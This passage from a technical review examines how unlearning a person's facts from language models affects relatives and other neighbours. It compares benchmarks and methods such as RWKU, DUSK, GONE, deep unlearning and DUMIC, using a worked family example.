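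$$L = L_{\mathrm{NPO}} + L_{\mathrm{RT}} + \lambda \, SW(\theta, \theta_0)$$

L<sub>NPO</sub> is the negative preference optimization loss on the forget set, and L<sub>RT</sub> is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. SW is a distance between the current weights θ and the original weights θ<sub>0</sub>, which estimates the least effort needed to rearrange one set of values into the other. λ sets how strongly this distance is penalized. The penalty is meant to allow large changes where they help the model forget and discourage them elsewhere.

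The unchanged Llama 3.1 8B model scored 51.2 for retention. Negative preference optimization alone reduced retention to 0.0 and scored 89.7 out of 100 for forgetting. Adding the retain set raised retention to 46.6 but lowered forgetting to 82.6. The full method also scored 46.6 for retention, with 87.8 for forgetting. Choi and colleagues conclude that training on neighbours is critical, but their retention score combines neighbours with general instructions, so it does not show retention for neighbours alone.

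### Newer ways to remove a person

Several teams have since tried to improve on these results, mostly using the RWKU questions. Han and colleagues adapted knowledge editing, which normally changes one fact at a time, to remove a whole person. They start with Wikidata facts one link away from the target. A husband is one link away, so the marriage is a candidate for the forget set. A selection step then keeps only the most informative facts.

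Treating a feed-forward part of the model as a lookup, their method searches for a change Δ to its weights W that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_f - M_f\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_r - M_r\|^2$$

K<sub>f</sub> contains the internal signals that statements about Mara produce, and M<sub>f</sub> contains new outputs that lead to an answer such as "unknown". K<sub>r</sub> and M<sub>r</sub> are the signals and outputs that should stay the same. The first term removes facts about Mara, and the second protects everything else. Han and colleagues estimate the second term from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, so it protects knowledge in general but does not specifically protect facts about Tomas.

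Edits for separate statements about a person can also pull the weights in conflicting directions, so that some facts survive. Consistency-aware editing, a method from Han and colleagues, adds a penalty that keeps each edit close to the average of the others. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the score on the targets from 79.6 to 15.9 percent and the score on neighbours from 90.7 to 72.2. Compared with negative preference optimization, it made the model forget more about the targets and preserved about as much about the neighbours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods differed little. Consistency-aware editing was weaker on questions that did not name the target, such as one about "Tomas's wife".

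Those figures are averages over 100 people, and the losses around particular people can be much larger. In a separate comparison on ten people, the same method lowered the neighbour score of Llama 3 8B from 87.6 to 53.5 percent, a loss of 34 points rather than 18.5.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, worked on the forget set. They argue that a person requesting deletion should supply only a name, because a longer submission could leak private information or include other people's data. Including other people's data could cause the company to erase facts about someone who did not request it.

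The MAGE system prompts the model about the target ten times and keeps the names and other items that appear in at least two answers. It then prompts the model about each item in connection with the target and builds a map of what the model associates with that person. It uses the map to generate forget questions whose answer is always the target, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014 (Taylor Swift). It also generates neighbour questions from parts of the map that leave out the target, including one whose answer is Ed Sheeran.

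This classifies two questions about the same marriage differently. "Who is Tomas's wife?" is a forget question because the answer is Mara. "Who is Mara's husband?" fits neither set, because it mentions Mara but she is not the answer.

Li and colleagues tested MAGE on eight famous people with Llama 2 7B, now an old model. Combined with negative preference optimization, MAGE lowered the score on the targets from 67.8 to 33.0 percent and the score on the neighbours from 69.0 to 40.4. Forget sets made with Ma and colleagues' questioning method removed nothing measurable, leaving the targets at 68.4 and the neighbours at 67.9. With ELUDe's questions, which GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia, the targets scored 36.9 and the neighbours 45.3. In this comparison, the forget sets that removed more about the targets also lowered the neighbours' scores more.

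Training on neighbour questions from the map helped only a little. With gradient difference, replacing general Wikipedia text with those questions raised the neighbour score from 56.4 to 58.4 percent.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of true statements in the forget set from none to all, and the results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that matching the model's own patterns of association may matter more than accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the model mainly learns not to produce the target's name, since every answer is that name, whether true or not. If so, the method is more like blocking a name than removing facts.

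### Facts that several documents repeat

Another way to decide which facts to delete is by how many sources support them. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in DUSK, which uses 120 invented professors and five documents. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The model has to forget the facts about the 12 professors found only in one chosen document, while keeping the facts about the 60 shared professors.

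Under this rule, the model should forget the marriage if only the deleted document mentions it and keep it if another document does too. It doesn't matter whether the fact is mainly about Mara or about Tomas.

Jeung and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents. The model scored 83.8 percent on facts unique to the document they wanted to delete and 98.6 percent on shared facts. A model retrained without that document scored 5.2 and 98.3 percent, so leaving out one of the five sources had almost no effect on the shared facts. None of the nine unlearning methods came close to the retrained model's results. Gradient ascent lowered the score on unique facts to 24.3 percent, but it also lowered the score on shared facts to 50.7. Negative preference optimization preserved more of the shared facts, at 73.4 percent, but scored 43.0 on the unique ones.

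Jeung and colleagues ended each run once the score on facts found only in the other documents fell below 70 percent, and a different cut-off would have changed these figures. Still, on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the model trained with gradient ascent scored 37.5 percent and the retrained model 40.6, so a company that ran only such tests would have missed most of the damage.

Each professor's profile in DUSK names a closest colleague, and this is the link in these benchmarks most similar to Mara's connection with Wei. But DUSK classifies whole profiles as shared or unique, and it does not measure what happens to the model's knowledge of the colleague.

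### A test that leaves out the contested facts

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built their benchmark from networks of facts instead of documents. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, and the rest from a collection of common-sense knowledge. The model has to forget one fact at a time, rather than everything about a person, and keep other facts about the same subject.

The retained facts have to be far from the deleted one. Suppose the model must forget (Mara, husband, Tomas). Each retained fact must connect Mara to something more than three links from Tomas, where a link is one fact that joins two entries. Paths through Mara don't count, because they would put any two entries she is connected to only two links apart. Iris and Erik are one link from Tomas because he is their father, so the test excludes the facts that they are Mara's children. If the shipyard that employs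 Tomas is in Turku, where Mara was born, he is two links from the city, and the test excludes her birthplace too. Her paper with Wei could stay if nothing connects Wei to Tomas.

Dahal and colleagues' rule makes sense because if the model could work out the deleted fact from a retained one, the test would require it to forget and preserve the same information. But the rule also excludes from the test most of the facts that Mara's family might disagree about.

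GONE does not test facts about marriages. The relations it removes include citizenship, education and the director of a film, while those it may retain for a person include occupation, employer, birthplace, father and mother. Neither list includes husband or wife. A model might have to forget where Iris studied and still name her mother, but it never has to forget or preserve the fact that Tomas is married to Mara.

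Dahal and colleagues propose NEDS, which combines negative preference optimization with ordinary training on ten facts near the deleted one. On Llama 3 8B, NEDS removed the deleted facts completely by their measure, while the score on retained facts fell from 72.8 to 69.8 percent. Negative preference optimization alone left an overlap of 36.5 percent with the correct answers. When the question gave the answer and asked for the subject, the overlap was 79.1 percent with negative preference optimization alone and 27.5 percent with NEDS.

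Under some methods, the score for retained facts rose after unlearning, so it reflects more than what the model preserved. With negative preference optimization on Llama 3 8B, it went from 72.8 to 93.8 percent. Dahal and colleagues compared how similar the model's internal signals were for retained and deleted facts. Even among these remote facts, the quarter most similar to the deleted ones kept a lower average answer probability than the least similar quarter, 0.75 against 0.85.

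Dahal and colleagues also ran NEDS on RWKU, where the neighbours are closely connected to the target. The neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 57.7 percent, more than the target score, which fell from 79.6 to 50.9. They say that this is natural when neighbours are entangled with the target, and they present it as a reason to prefer GONE's clearer boundaries. The RWKU result is more relevant to Tomas, because his life is entangled with Mara's.

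### Which scores can be compared

The table shows scores in percent before and after unlearning. A lower forget score means the model has forgotten more, and a higher retained score means it has kept more. GONE gives higher scores for more forgetting, so the table shows its forget scores subtracted from 100.

| Test and method | Model | Forget score | Retained score | Facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
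| RWKU, 100 people, negative preference optimization | Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 26.2 | 90.7 → 72.6 | Neighbours of a famous person |
| RWKU, 100 people, consistency-aware editing | Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 15.9 | 90.7 → 72.2 | Neighbours of a famous person |
| RWKU, NEDS | Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 50.9 | 90.7 → 57.7 | Neighbours of a famous person |
| RWKU, 100 people, consistency-aware editing | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 → 19.8 | 79.7 → 64.7 | Neighbours of a famous person |
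| RWKU, 10 people, consistency-aware editing | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 → 12.4 | 72.0 → 48.1 | Neighbours of a famous person |
| RWKU, 8 people, MAGE with negative preference optimization | Llama 2 7B | 67.8 → 33.0 | 69.0 → 40.4 | Neighbours of a famous person |
| DUSK, negative preference optimization | Llama 3 8B | 83.8 → 43.0 | 98.6 → 73.4 | Facts that other documents repeat |
| GONE, NEDS | Llama 3 8B | 92.6 → 0.0 | 72.8 → 69.8 | Distant facts about the same subject |

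The first three rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same model and the same kinds of question, but NEDS trained only a LoRA adapter, while the other two methods changed the model's own weights. The remaining RWKU rows use different models or people, and a small drop from a low starting score can mean as much damage as a larger drop from a high one.

The retained scores from DUSK and GONE are not comparable with RWKU's. DUSK tests facts that four other documents repeat and GONE tests facts more than three links away, while RWKU tests facts such as those about someone's husband. NEDS's loss of only three points on GONE is therefore not evidence that it protects facts about relatives. Ma and colleagues' p-values and Choi and colleagues' combined scores measure other things, so they cannot go in the table.

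All the models in the table are small by current standards and date from 2023 or 2024. Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on RWKU's people with three models, including the newer Qwen 3.5 9B, but their main results cover general ability rather than neighbours.

### Requesters who are not famous

Researchers choose famous people because a test of forgetting needs facts that the model can already state. Jin and colleagues kept only questions about their targets that Llama 3 8B could already answer. GONE similarly includes only subjects with at least 12 sitelinks, which connect a Wikidata entry to pages on Wikipedia and related sites. Most people who ask a company to remove their data would not qualify for either test.

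For a famous person, an engineer can build a forget set from a long Wikipedia page and find neighbours by following its links. Mara has no page, so the engineer would have to question the model, and Ma and colleagues' algorithms did worst in that situation. MAGE took about 14 rounds of questions to build a map for an invented TOFU author and 88 for a famous person, because the model associated so little with the invented authors. Li and colleagues compared MAGE's forget questions with the true details of a TOFU profile and found that MAGE had recovered the awards and some of the books but missed the parents' jobs. A forget set for Mara could similarly leave out her family, even if the model can still answer questions about them.

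Dahal and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that even little-known people usually have enough connections, such as an employer and a place of residence, for a method like theirs to work. That may be true, but their benchmark excludes the people needed to test it.

Unlearning might be easier for a private person, because the model has learned fewer facts about her, and less firmly. The facts about her family would also be fewer and less firmly learned. RWKU's neighbours are well known, and a model has probably been trained on many texts that mention them but not the target. It may have learned about Tomas's job from only one or two pages, and both may also mention Mara. None of these benchmarks measures how often such facts survive unlearning.

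## Facts that can be worked out from what the model still knows about relatives

Suppose Mara makes a narrower request. She doesn't mind if the model states her birthplace or names her husband, but she wants it to forget that Iris is her child. The company runs an unlearning method on that one triple, (Mara, child, Iris), and the model stops naming Iris when users ask about Mara's children. It still names Tomas as Mara's husband and Iris's father, so a user who asks about both relationships will conclude that Mara is probably Iris's mother. The model also still names Erik as Mara's child and Iris's brother, which leads to the same conclusion.

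These four triples are supporting facts, meaning someone can combine them to work out the deleted fact. Two of them, which name Iris's father and brother, don't mention Mara.

### When a deleted fact still follows from the others

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave this problem an exact definition. Write K for the model's knowledge base, meaning all the triples it holds, and R for a set of rules about how facts combine. One such rule is

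$$(X,\ \text{husband},\ Z)\ \wedge\ (Y,\ \text{father},\ Z)\ \rightarrow\ (X,\ \text{child},\ Y)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the letters can stand for any names. If X is Mara, Y is Iris and Z is Tomas, then by this rule the deleted fact follows from two facts the model still holds. Under another rule, if Erik is Mara's child and Iris's brother, then Iris is also Mara's child.

The deductive closure, written Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it under the rules R. It can be built by adding to K every conclusion the rules allow, and repeating until they add nothing new. The repetition is needed because a new conclusion may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

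Let k be the fact to forget and U the set of facts that an unlearning method actually removed. The method has deeply unlearned k if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\ R)$$

If the method removed k but k still follows from the remaining facts, the unlearning is superficial.

A method could pass this test by erasing everything, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set, U*. Removing all of U* makes k impossible to deduce, but removing only part of it does not. For Mara's request, a minimal set contains the target, one fact from the path through Tomas, and one from the path through Erik. There are two choices on each path, so there are four minimal sets. (The triple (Iris, mother, Mara) counts here as the same fact as the target, since each implies the other.)

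Two scores compare what a method removed with what it should have removed:

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

Vertical bars denote the number of facts in a set. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

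Suppose the model holds seven facts: the target, the four supporting facts, Mara's birthplace and Tomas's job. A method removes the target, the marriage and, by accident, the job. Its recall is 2/3 because it has removed two of the three facts in the minimal set and still has to remove one from the path through Erik. The method's accuracy is 3/4 because the model keeps three of the four facts outside that set.

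The rules don't always hold in real families. If Tomas had Iris with an earlier partner, Mara would be her stepmother, and Erik might be only a half-brother. The published list of ten rules for deducing a child also seems to contain a misprint. Two of the rules would count a daughter's husband or a son's wife as a child, and the husband-and-father rule from the paper's main example is missing.

### A test on invented families

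Wu and colleagues first considered using real facts from Wikipedia's data but found them too incomplete. The data sometimes listed one country as another's neighbour but not the reverse. Dahal and colleagues later built chains of real facts from Wikidata, mostly using relations with a single correct answer, such as a film's director and that director's country.

For the 2024 test, Wu and colleagues instead invented 100 people across four generations. The dataset has 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules that connect the family facts. They trained GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on these facts. They then chose 55 family facts, five for each of 11 relationships, and tried to make each model forget them one at a time.

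The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, task vector, and "Who's Harry Potter", named after an early unlearning experiment. The last two both begin by training a copy of the model on the target fact until it overfits. The task vector method then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. "Who's Harry Potter" lowers the probability of words that the extra training made more likely, without changing the original model's weights.

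Every method has a setting that controls how much it removes. Wu and colleagues varied this setting and recorded the accuracy when recall was at least 0.8, and the recall when accuracy was at least 0.8. No method reached 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B did best, with an accuracy of 0.77 at the required recall and a recall of 0.75 at the required accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.77, deeply removing a single fact also removed nearly a quarter of everything else the model had learned about the 100 people.

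Most of that damage was to family facts. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 percent of the biographical facts at the required recall, but only about 60 percent of the family facts. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the family facts being closer to the target, which is itself a family fact. If the same happened in Mara's case, gradient ascent would be more likely to erase who Tomas's children are than what his job is.

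Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss, so the difficulty was removing the supporting facts. For some targets, deep unlearning required removing more than ten facts. The forget set contained only the target, so the methods had no information about which supporting facts to remove. The test therefore measured whether forgetting the target would also remove the right supporting facts.

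The larger models did somewhat better, perhaps because they represent the connections between facts more fully. But all four models are now old and small, and they differ in many ways besides size.

### Chains of uncertain facts

Many inferences are only probable, and models are more confident of some facts than others. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore gave each fact a confidence level and replaced the fixed rules with a judge. They considered both certain inferences, such as that if A is married to B, then B is married to A, and probable ones, such as that an employee lives near the workplace.

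The researchers chose 200 real facts that each model already held from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each target fact, they started from its subject and asked the model about possible links to nearby entries in the database. They kept the links that the model affirmed with enough confidence and repeated the process from the linked entries, up to three links from the subject. They then asked another language model, o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how well the target followed from the collected facts, and to ignore any other knowledge.

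The effectiveness score is the average relative drop in this rating after unlearning. Wei and colleagues computed it once from the target fact alone and once with the supporting facts included. They compared five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Including the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20 percent in most cases, and by more than 30 percent in over half. With negative preference optimization and LoRA on Qwen2.5, for instance, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.244.

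Supporting facts that the model held with low confidence also contributed. When Wei and colleagues counted only the high-confidence ones, unlearning appeared more effective, so a test that ignores uncertain facts can miss some of what a user could infer. They also noticed that when a model kept at least 80 percent of its answers about nearby facts, it largely kept the supporting facts too. Preserving what the model knows about Mara's relatives may therefore preserve the facts from which a user could infer what was deleted about her.

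One published example concerns Robyn Miller, a co-creator of the video game *Myst*. After unlearning, the model was no longer confident that he worked at the company Cyan Worlds, but it still retained the claim that he had "edited" Cyan Worlds. The judge inferred his job from that claim. In another case, the judge inferred that an architecture firm had created a building in Toronto because the model associated the firm with the company that owned it.

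These inferences are reasonable guesses, not proofs, and their ratings depend on who is judging. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of human raters on 50 targets, but in one published disagreement a human gave 4 out of 5 to a chain that placed a county inside one of its own towns, while the judge gave the same target 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of judge can miss inferences, that the database lacks some facts the models hold, and that a determined adversary might do better than either.

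### Conclusions that the model has stored separately

A user doesn't have to deduce anything if the model learned the conclusion directly. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) studied this by training a very small language model, with 31 million weights, from scratch on artificial facts. In one experiment, the facts came in threes, like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". The third follows from the other two, but the training data included all three.

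The researchers then made the model forget an entire relation, the equivalent of where everyone works, by training it to give the same answer for every person. This had no effect on the model's knowledge of the implied relation, the equivalent of where everyone lives.

The model had apparently stored the implied facts as separate entries. If it had learned to combine the other two facts instead, the implied ones would have taken almost no extra room. But it could hold only about 80,000 subjects accurately, compared with 120,000 when the facts had no such connections. Training five times as long on 120,000 subjects did not solve the problem.

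In a related experiment, one relation always determined another, and the model was trained to forget the first. How much of the second the model retained depended on how many directions in its weights the training could change. When the training could change all of them, the model retained the second relation almost completely.

A 31-million-weight model trained on number codes is a long way from a commercial chatbot, and setting every answer to the same value is an unusual kind of forgetting. Still, web text often states both a fact and its consequences. If one page gives Tomas's employer and another gives his home town, removing the first fact may leave the second intact. (Correcting a fact raises the related question of which of its consequences should change with it.)

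### Searching for supporting facts and cutting the cheapest ones

If forgetting doesn't spread to the supporting facts by itself, engineers can find those facts and add them to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), a procedure that works with existing unlearning methods and has three steps.

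1. **Search.** The program starts from the subject of the target fact and asks the model for related facts. It collects the names in the answers, along with names that a decoding tool detects in the model's internal signals but that the model left out of its answer. For each name, it asks the model whether there is a connecting relation. It then repeats the process from the new names, looking for paths that end at the target's object.
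2. **Check.** A path can connect two people without showing how they are related, so a language model judges whether the facts on each path really imply the target. The program also turns every fact into a multiple-choice question and keeps only those that the original model answers correctly and confidently. The confidence comes from the model's answer probabilities, which the researchers adjust to match how often its answers are right.
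3. **Cut.** The program chooses a set of facts that breaks every remaining path, then adds the target and passes the whole set to an unlearning method.

There are usually many ways to break all the paths. DUMIC treats the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of removing it and chooses the cut with the lowest total:

$$C^* \in \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

C ranges over all sets of supporting facts that break every path, and c(t) is the model's confidence in fact t before unlearning. This is a minimum cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Weighting facts by confidence is meant to limit the damage by sparing the facts in which the model has the most confidence.

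Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on facts from the seven Harry Potter novels, which many models know well. The books describe many families, so a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know who their parents are. The researchers extracted 4,122 triples about 1,862 people, places and other entries. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths as targets.

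The experiment compared three forget sets. The first contained only the targets, the second contained the targets and every supporting fact the search had found, and the third contained the targets and the facts in the minimum cut. These sets had 100, 616 and 236 examples for Qwen3.5-27B, and 100, 639 and 232 for Gemma4-31B.

The forgetting score measures how thoroughly unlearning broke the supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the changed model gets any question about its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative drop in confidence for the weakest fact on the path. The table's other score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

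| Model and unlearning method | Targets only: forgetting / nearby facts | All supporting facts: forgetting / nearby facts | Minimum cut: forgetting / nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, negative preference optimization | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.965 / 0.647 | 0.926 / 0.777 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the same with a retain set | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
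| Gemma4-31B, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma4-31B, negative preference optimization | 0.568 / 0.897 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.700 / 0.900 |
| Gemma4-31B, the same with a retain set | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

On Qwen3.5-27B, removing only the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting achieved by removing every supporting fact, and it changed fewer answers about nearby facts. Negative preference optimization with a retain set gave the best balance between forgetting and preserving those answers.

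The perfect forgetting scores on Gemma4-31B are misleading. A wrong answer counts as a broken path, so a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. In both cases, the model's score on a reasoning test had fallen to zero. The minimum cut avoided this collapse, but it left many more supporting paths usable than it did on Qwen3.5-27B.

Part of DUMIC's advantage comes from its larger forget set. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set for Qwen3.5-27B to 236 examples, the same number as DUMIC's, the forgetting score under negative preference optimization rose from 0.794 to 0.893, compared with 0.926 for DUMIC. Across the five unlearning methods tested, the extra examples accounted for between a third and three quarters of DUMIC's improvement over the original target-only set. Unlearning with the enlarged target-only sets also preserved more nearby facts than DUMIC in every case.

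The search missed some paths. It found none for 4 of the 100 targets on Qwen3.5-27B and 7 on Gemma4-31B. On Gemma4-31B, it produced 1,376 usable paths, while a search of the facts extracted from the books found 2,794. Without the names from the model's internal signals, the number of targets with no path on Gemma4-31B rose from 7 to 24.

Forgetting also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen3.5-27B, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. The score for one method, a simplified version of negative preference optimization, fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. The decline matters because a company could easily receive requests that cover more than 200 facts.

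### The cheapest cut for Mara

Suppose that the search finds exactly two paths from Mara to Iris, and that the model holds the facts on them with these confidences:

| Path | Supporting fact | Confidence | Names Mara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Tomas | (Mara, husband, Tomas) | 0.9 | Yes |
| Through Tomas | (Iris, father, Tomas) | 0.6 | No |
| Through Erik | (Mara, child, Erik) | 0.8 | Yes |
| Through Erik | (Iris, brother, Erik) | 0.5 | No |

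The paths have no fact in common, so the minimum cut takes the fact with the lower weight from each. It removes the facts about who Iris's father and brother are, with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The lowest-weight cut that uses only facts naming Mara removes her marriage and her link to Erik, with a total weight of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. DUMIC would choose the first cut, so the model would forget who Iris's father and brother are because her mother asked it to forget one fact, and Iris might well object to that.

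The cost rule leads to this result because it measures how strongly the model has learned a fact and ignores whom the fact is about. If a requester is better known than her relatives, the model has probably learned the facts about them less strongly than the facts about her, so the facts about them are easier to remove.

The published tests would not reveal the harm to Iris. The score for nearby facts leaves out every supporting fact, including the ones in the cut. In Mara's case, the score could include Tomas's job but not who Iris's father or brother is, so the model could forget both relationships and still get a perfect score.

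An engineer could protect the relatives by giving every fact that doesn't name Mara infinite weight, so that the cut never deletes it. A cut would still exist, because every path from Mara to Iris begins with a fact that names Mara. But the model would lose the facts about her marriage and her son, which she was happy for it to keep and which are also facts about Tomas and Erik.

A compromise is to remove one fact of each kind, such as Iris's father and Mara's link to Erik, at a cost of 1.4. This is riskier if the search has missed a fact. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Erik's father is Tomas. A user could then learn that Iris's brother is Erik, Erik's father is Tomas and Tomas is married to Mara, and again conclude that Iris is Mara's daughter. The cuts costing 1.1 and 1.7 both break this third path, because the first removes all of Iris's family connections and the second removes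 all of Mara's.

### Removing everything about her

If Mara asks the company to remove everything about her, the task is simpler in one respect. The company only has to remove every fact that names her, and it can keep other facts about Iris's father and brother.

In all ten of Wu and colleagues' published rules for deducing a child, every name in the conclusion also appears in at least one of the conditions. So if the company removes every fact that names Mara, nobody can use these rules to deduce one again. The first step to produce a fact naming her would need a condition that already names her. That condition couldn't be a remaining fact, because none of those name her, and it couldn't be an earlier conclusion, because this step would be the first to name her. The same holds for any number of rules of this form and for a chain of any length.

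The broader request therefore removes less information about Iris's family. If Mara asks the model to forget one fact and the company deletes as few facts as possible, the model no longer knows who Iris's mother, father and brother are. If Mara instead asks it to forget everything about herself, Iris's mother is the only one of the three it forgets.

Deleting the facts about Mara still removes information about other people. Of the six facts in the example that name her, only her birthplace concerns her alone. The other five also belong in the biographies of Tomas, Iris, Erik, Wei and Jonas, and the argument includes no reason to think these people would accept the loss.

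### Descriptions without names

The argument works only if every fact about Mara contains her name. A company that removes only the facts naming her would miss indirect ones such as "Tomas's wife was born in Turku", just as a forget set chosen by name does. Anyone who knows from a wedding notice that Tomas's wife is Mara can then work out that Mara was born in Turku, and no change to the model can remove what that person already knows.

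A second name causes the same problem. In the Harry Potter test, Wang and colleagues had to merge Lily Evans and Lily Potter, which are one woman's names before and after marriage. A company would need to do the same for a requester who had changed her name, so it would have to know both names.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods with several kinds of indirect question, including some that used an alias for the subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method reduced correct answers by 59 percent for direct questions but by only 40 percent for alias questions. Another method, which disrupts the model's internal signals for the forgotten material, reduced them by 22 percent for direct questions and 82 percent for alias questions. Because the results depended heavily on the form of the question, it is hard to infer from a few direct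 questions what a model would reveal about "Tomas's wife".

A company could add such descriptions to the forget set, but it would have to find them first. It would also have to decide which ones are specific enough to include, since "the wife of a man who works at the shipyard" might describe Mara or dozens of other women.

### Statistical guesses

A model can also answer a question about Mara correctly without storing any fact about her. If the training text mentions many people called Lind who come from Turku, the model may predict from her surname that she does too. The prediction depends on a pattern in other people's names and birthplaces, so the model can still make it after the company has removed every fact that names her.

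Relatives often share surnames and birthplaces. To make their invented families realistic, Wu and colleagues gave most children their father's surname and made them likely to share a parent's birthplace. Their test for deep unlearning uses 48 rules that cover only family relationships, so a method could pass it even if a user could still guess a person's birthplace from a relative's.

Weak clues can also undermine a minimum cut. DUMIC evaluates each path separately and classifies it as either a valid inference or not. After the minimum cut, the model might still connect Iris to the same surname, street and school as Erik. None of these shows that Mara is her mother, but together they make it likely.

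A correct guess may not mean the company has failed. A model retrained without any text about Mara might make the same guess, and under retraining equivalence the deletion would then count as successful. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) built this idea into their measurements in *When Forgotten Facts Return*. They studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These embeddings represent each person, thing and relation as a list of numbers, then use the lists to score how likely a triple is to be true.

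Facts in such a network predict one another. The researchers retrained an embedding without the forgotten facts. When they later trained it on other true facts, it partly recovered the forgotten ones. The researchers count only recovery beyond this level as a failure to forget.

By that standard, two recent unlearning methods failed on every network and type of embedding tested. In one case, the forgotten facts at first ranked almost as low as they did in the retrained embedding. After further ordinary training, they rose more than they did in the retrained embedding, and the difference was about as large as the drop that unlearning had caused.

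Forgotten facts came back because they share numbers with other facts. To forget Mara's marriage, an unlearning method changes the lists of numbers for Mara and Tomas, which also makes the model less accurate on other facts about Tomas. Later training on those facts repairs his list and brings back the marriage too. Fazel and colleagues designed a method that accounts for this repair. It reduced the excess recovery by 46 to 82 percent compared with the strongest earlier method for these networks.

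Language models may behave differently. Fazel and colleagues cite a test in which a language model retrained without facts about invented authors regained none of those facts during later training on other material. But invented authors usually have no relatives elsewhere in the data, so the model had little to work the facts out from. Mara has a husband, two children and a brother, and the company could add new text about any of them each time it updates the model.

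## Why forgetting one person damages what the model knows about others

The shared weights that let a forgotten fact come back also cause damage while the model is forgetting. When an unlearning method changes the weights that produce a fact about Mara, it also affects other facts that rely on those weights, including facts about people who did not ask to be forgotten. The damage to each fact depends on how much it relies on the same weights in the same way.

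### Shared representation

A model turns the words of a question into long lists of numbers called representations. "Mara's birthplace is" and "Tomas's birthplace is" produce similar representations because both ask for a birthplace. Training calculates the change to a layer's weights by multiplying the representation entering the layer by a correction signal that comes back from the answer. If two questions have similar representations and similar correction signals, a change made for one also affects the other.

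Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the link between France and Paris, but also by losing some of what "capital" means, or the expectation that an answer follows "is". They estimated that unlearning this sentence in Llama 3.2 1B would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as much as the France sentence itself. For more distant facts, the figure was around 8 percent.

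The French capital itself scored only 54 percent when the sentence was in German and 4 percent in Portuguese. In this example, the overlap depended more on wording than on meaning. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) cites earlier work with a similar result for people. Making a model forget when a Renaissance historian was born, for example, most affects its answers to questions with the same form, such as when Donald Trump was born.

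Erasing Mara's birthplace from the model could therefore damage its recall of Iris's birthplace, even if the model had not learned that Mara and Iris were related. It could damage recall of a stranger's birthplace for the same reason.

### The effect of one step

A short calculation gives the approximate size of the damage. The model's loss on a fact is its error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. The gradient of that loss is a list with one number per weight, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Write g<sub>F</sub> for the gradient of the fact to forget and g<sub>N</sub> for the gradient of a neighbour's fact. One step of gradient ascent moves the weights θ along g<sub>F</sub>, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

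$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

For a small step, the change in the neighbour's loss is roughly the change in each weight times the slope for that weight, added up over all the weights. That sum is the dot product of the two gradients:

$$L_N(\theta') - L_N(\theta) \approx \eta\; g_F \cdot g_N = \eta\, \|g_F\|\, \|g_N\| \cos\varphi$$

The double bars denote the length of a gradient, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, the step makes the neighbour's fact more likely.

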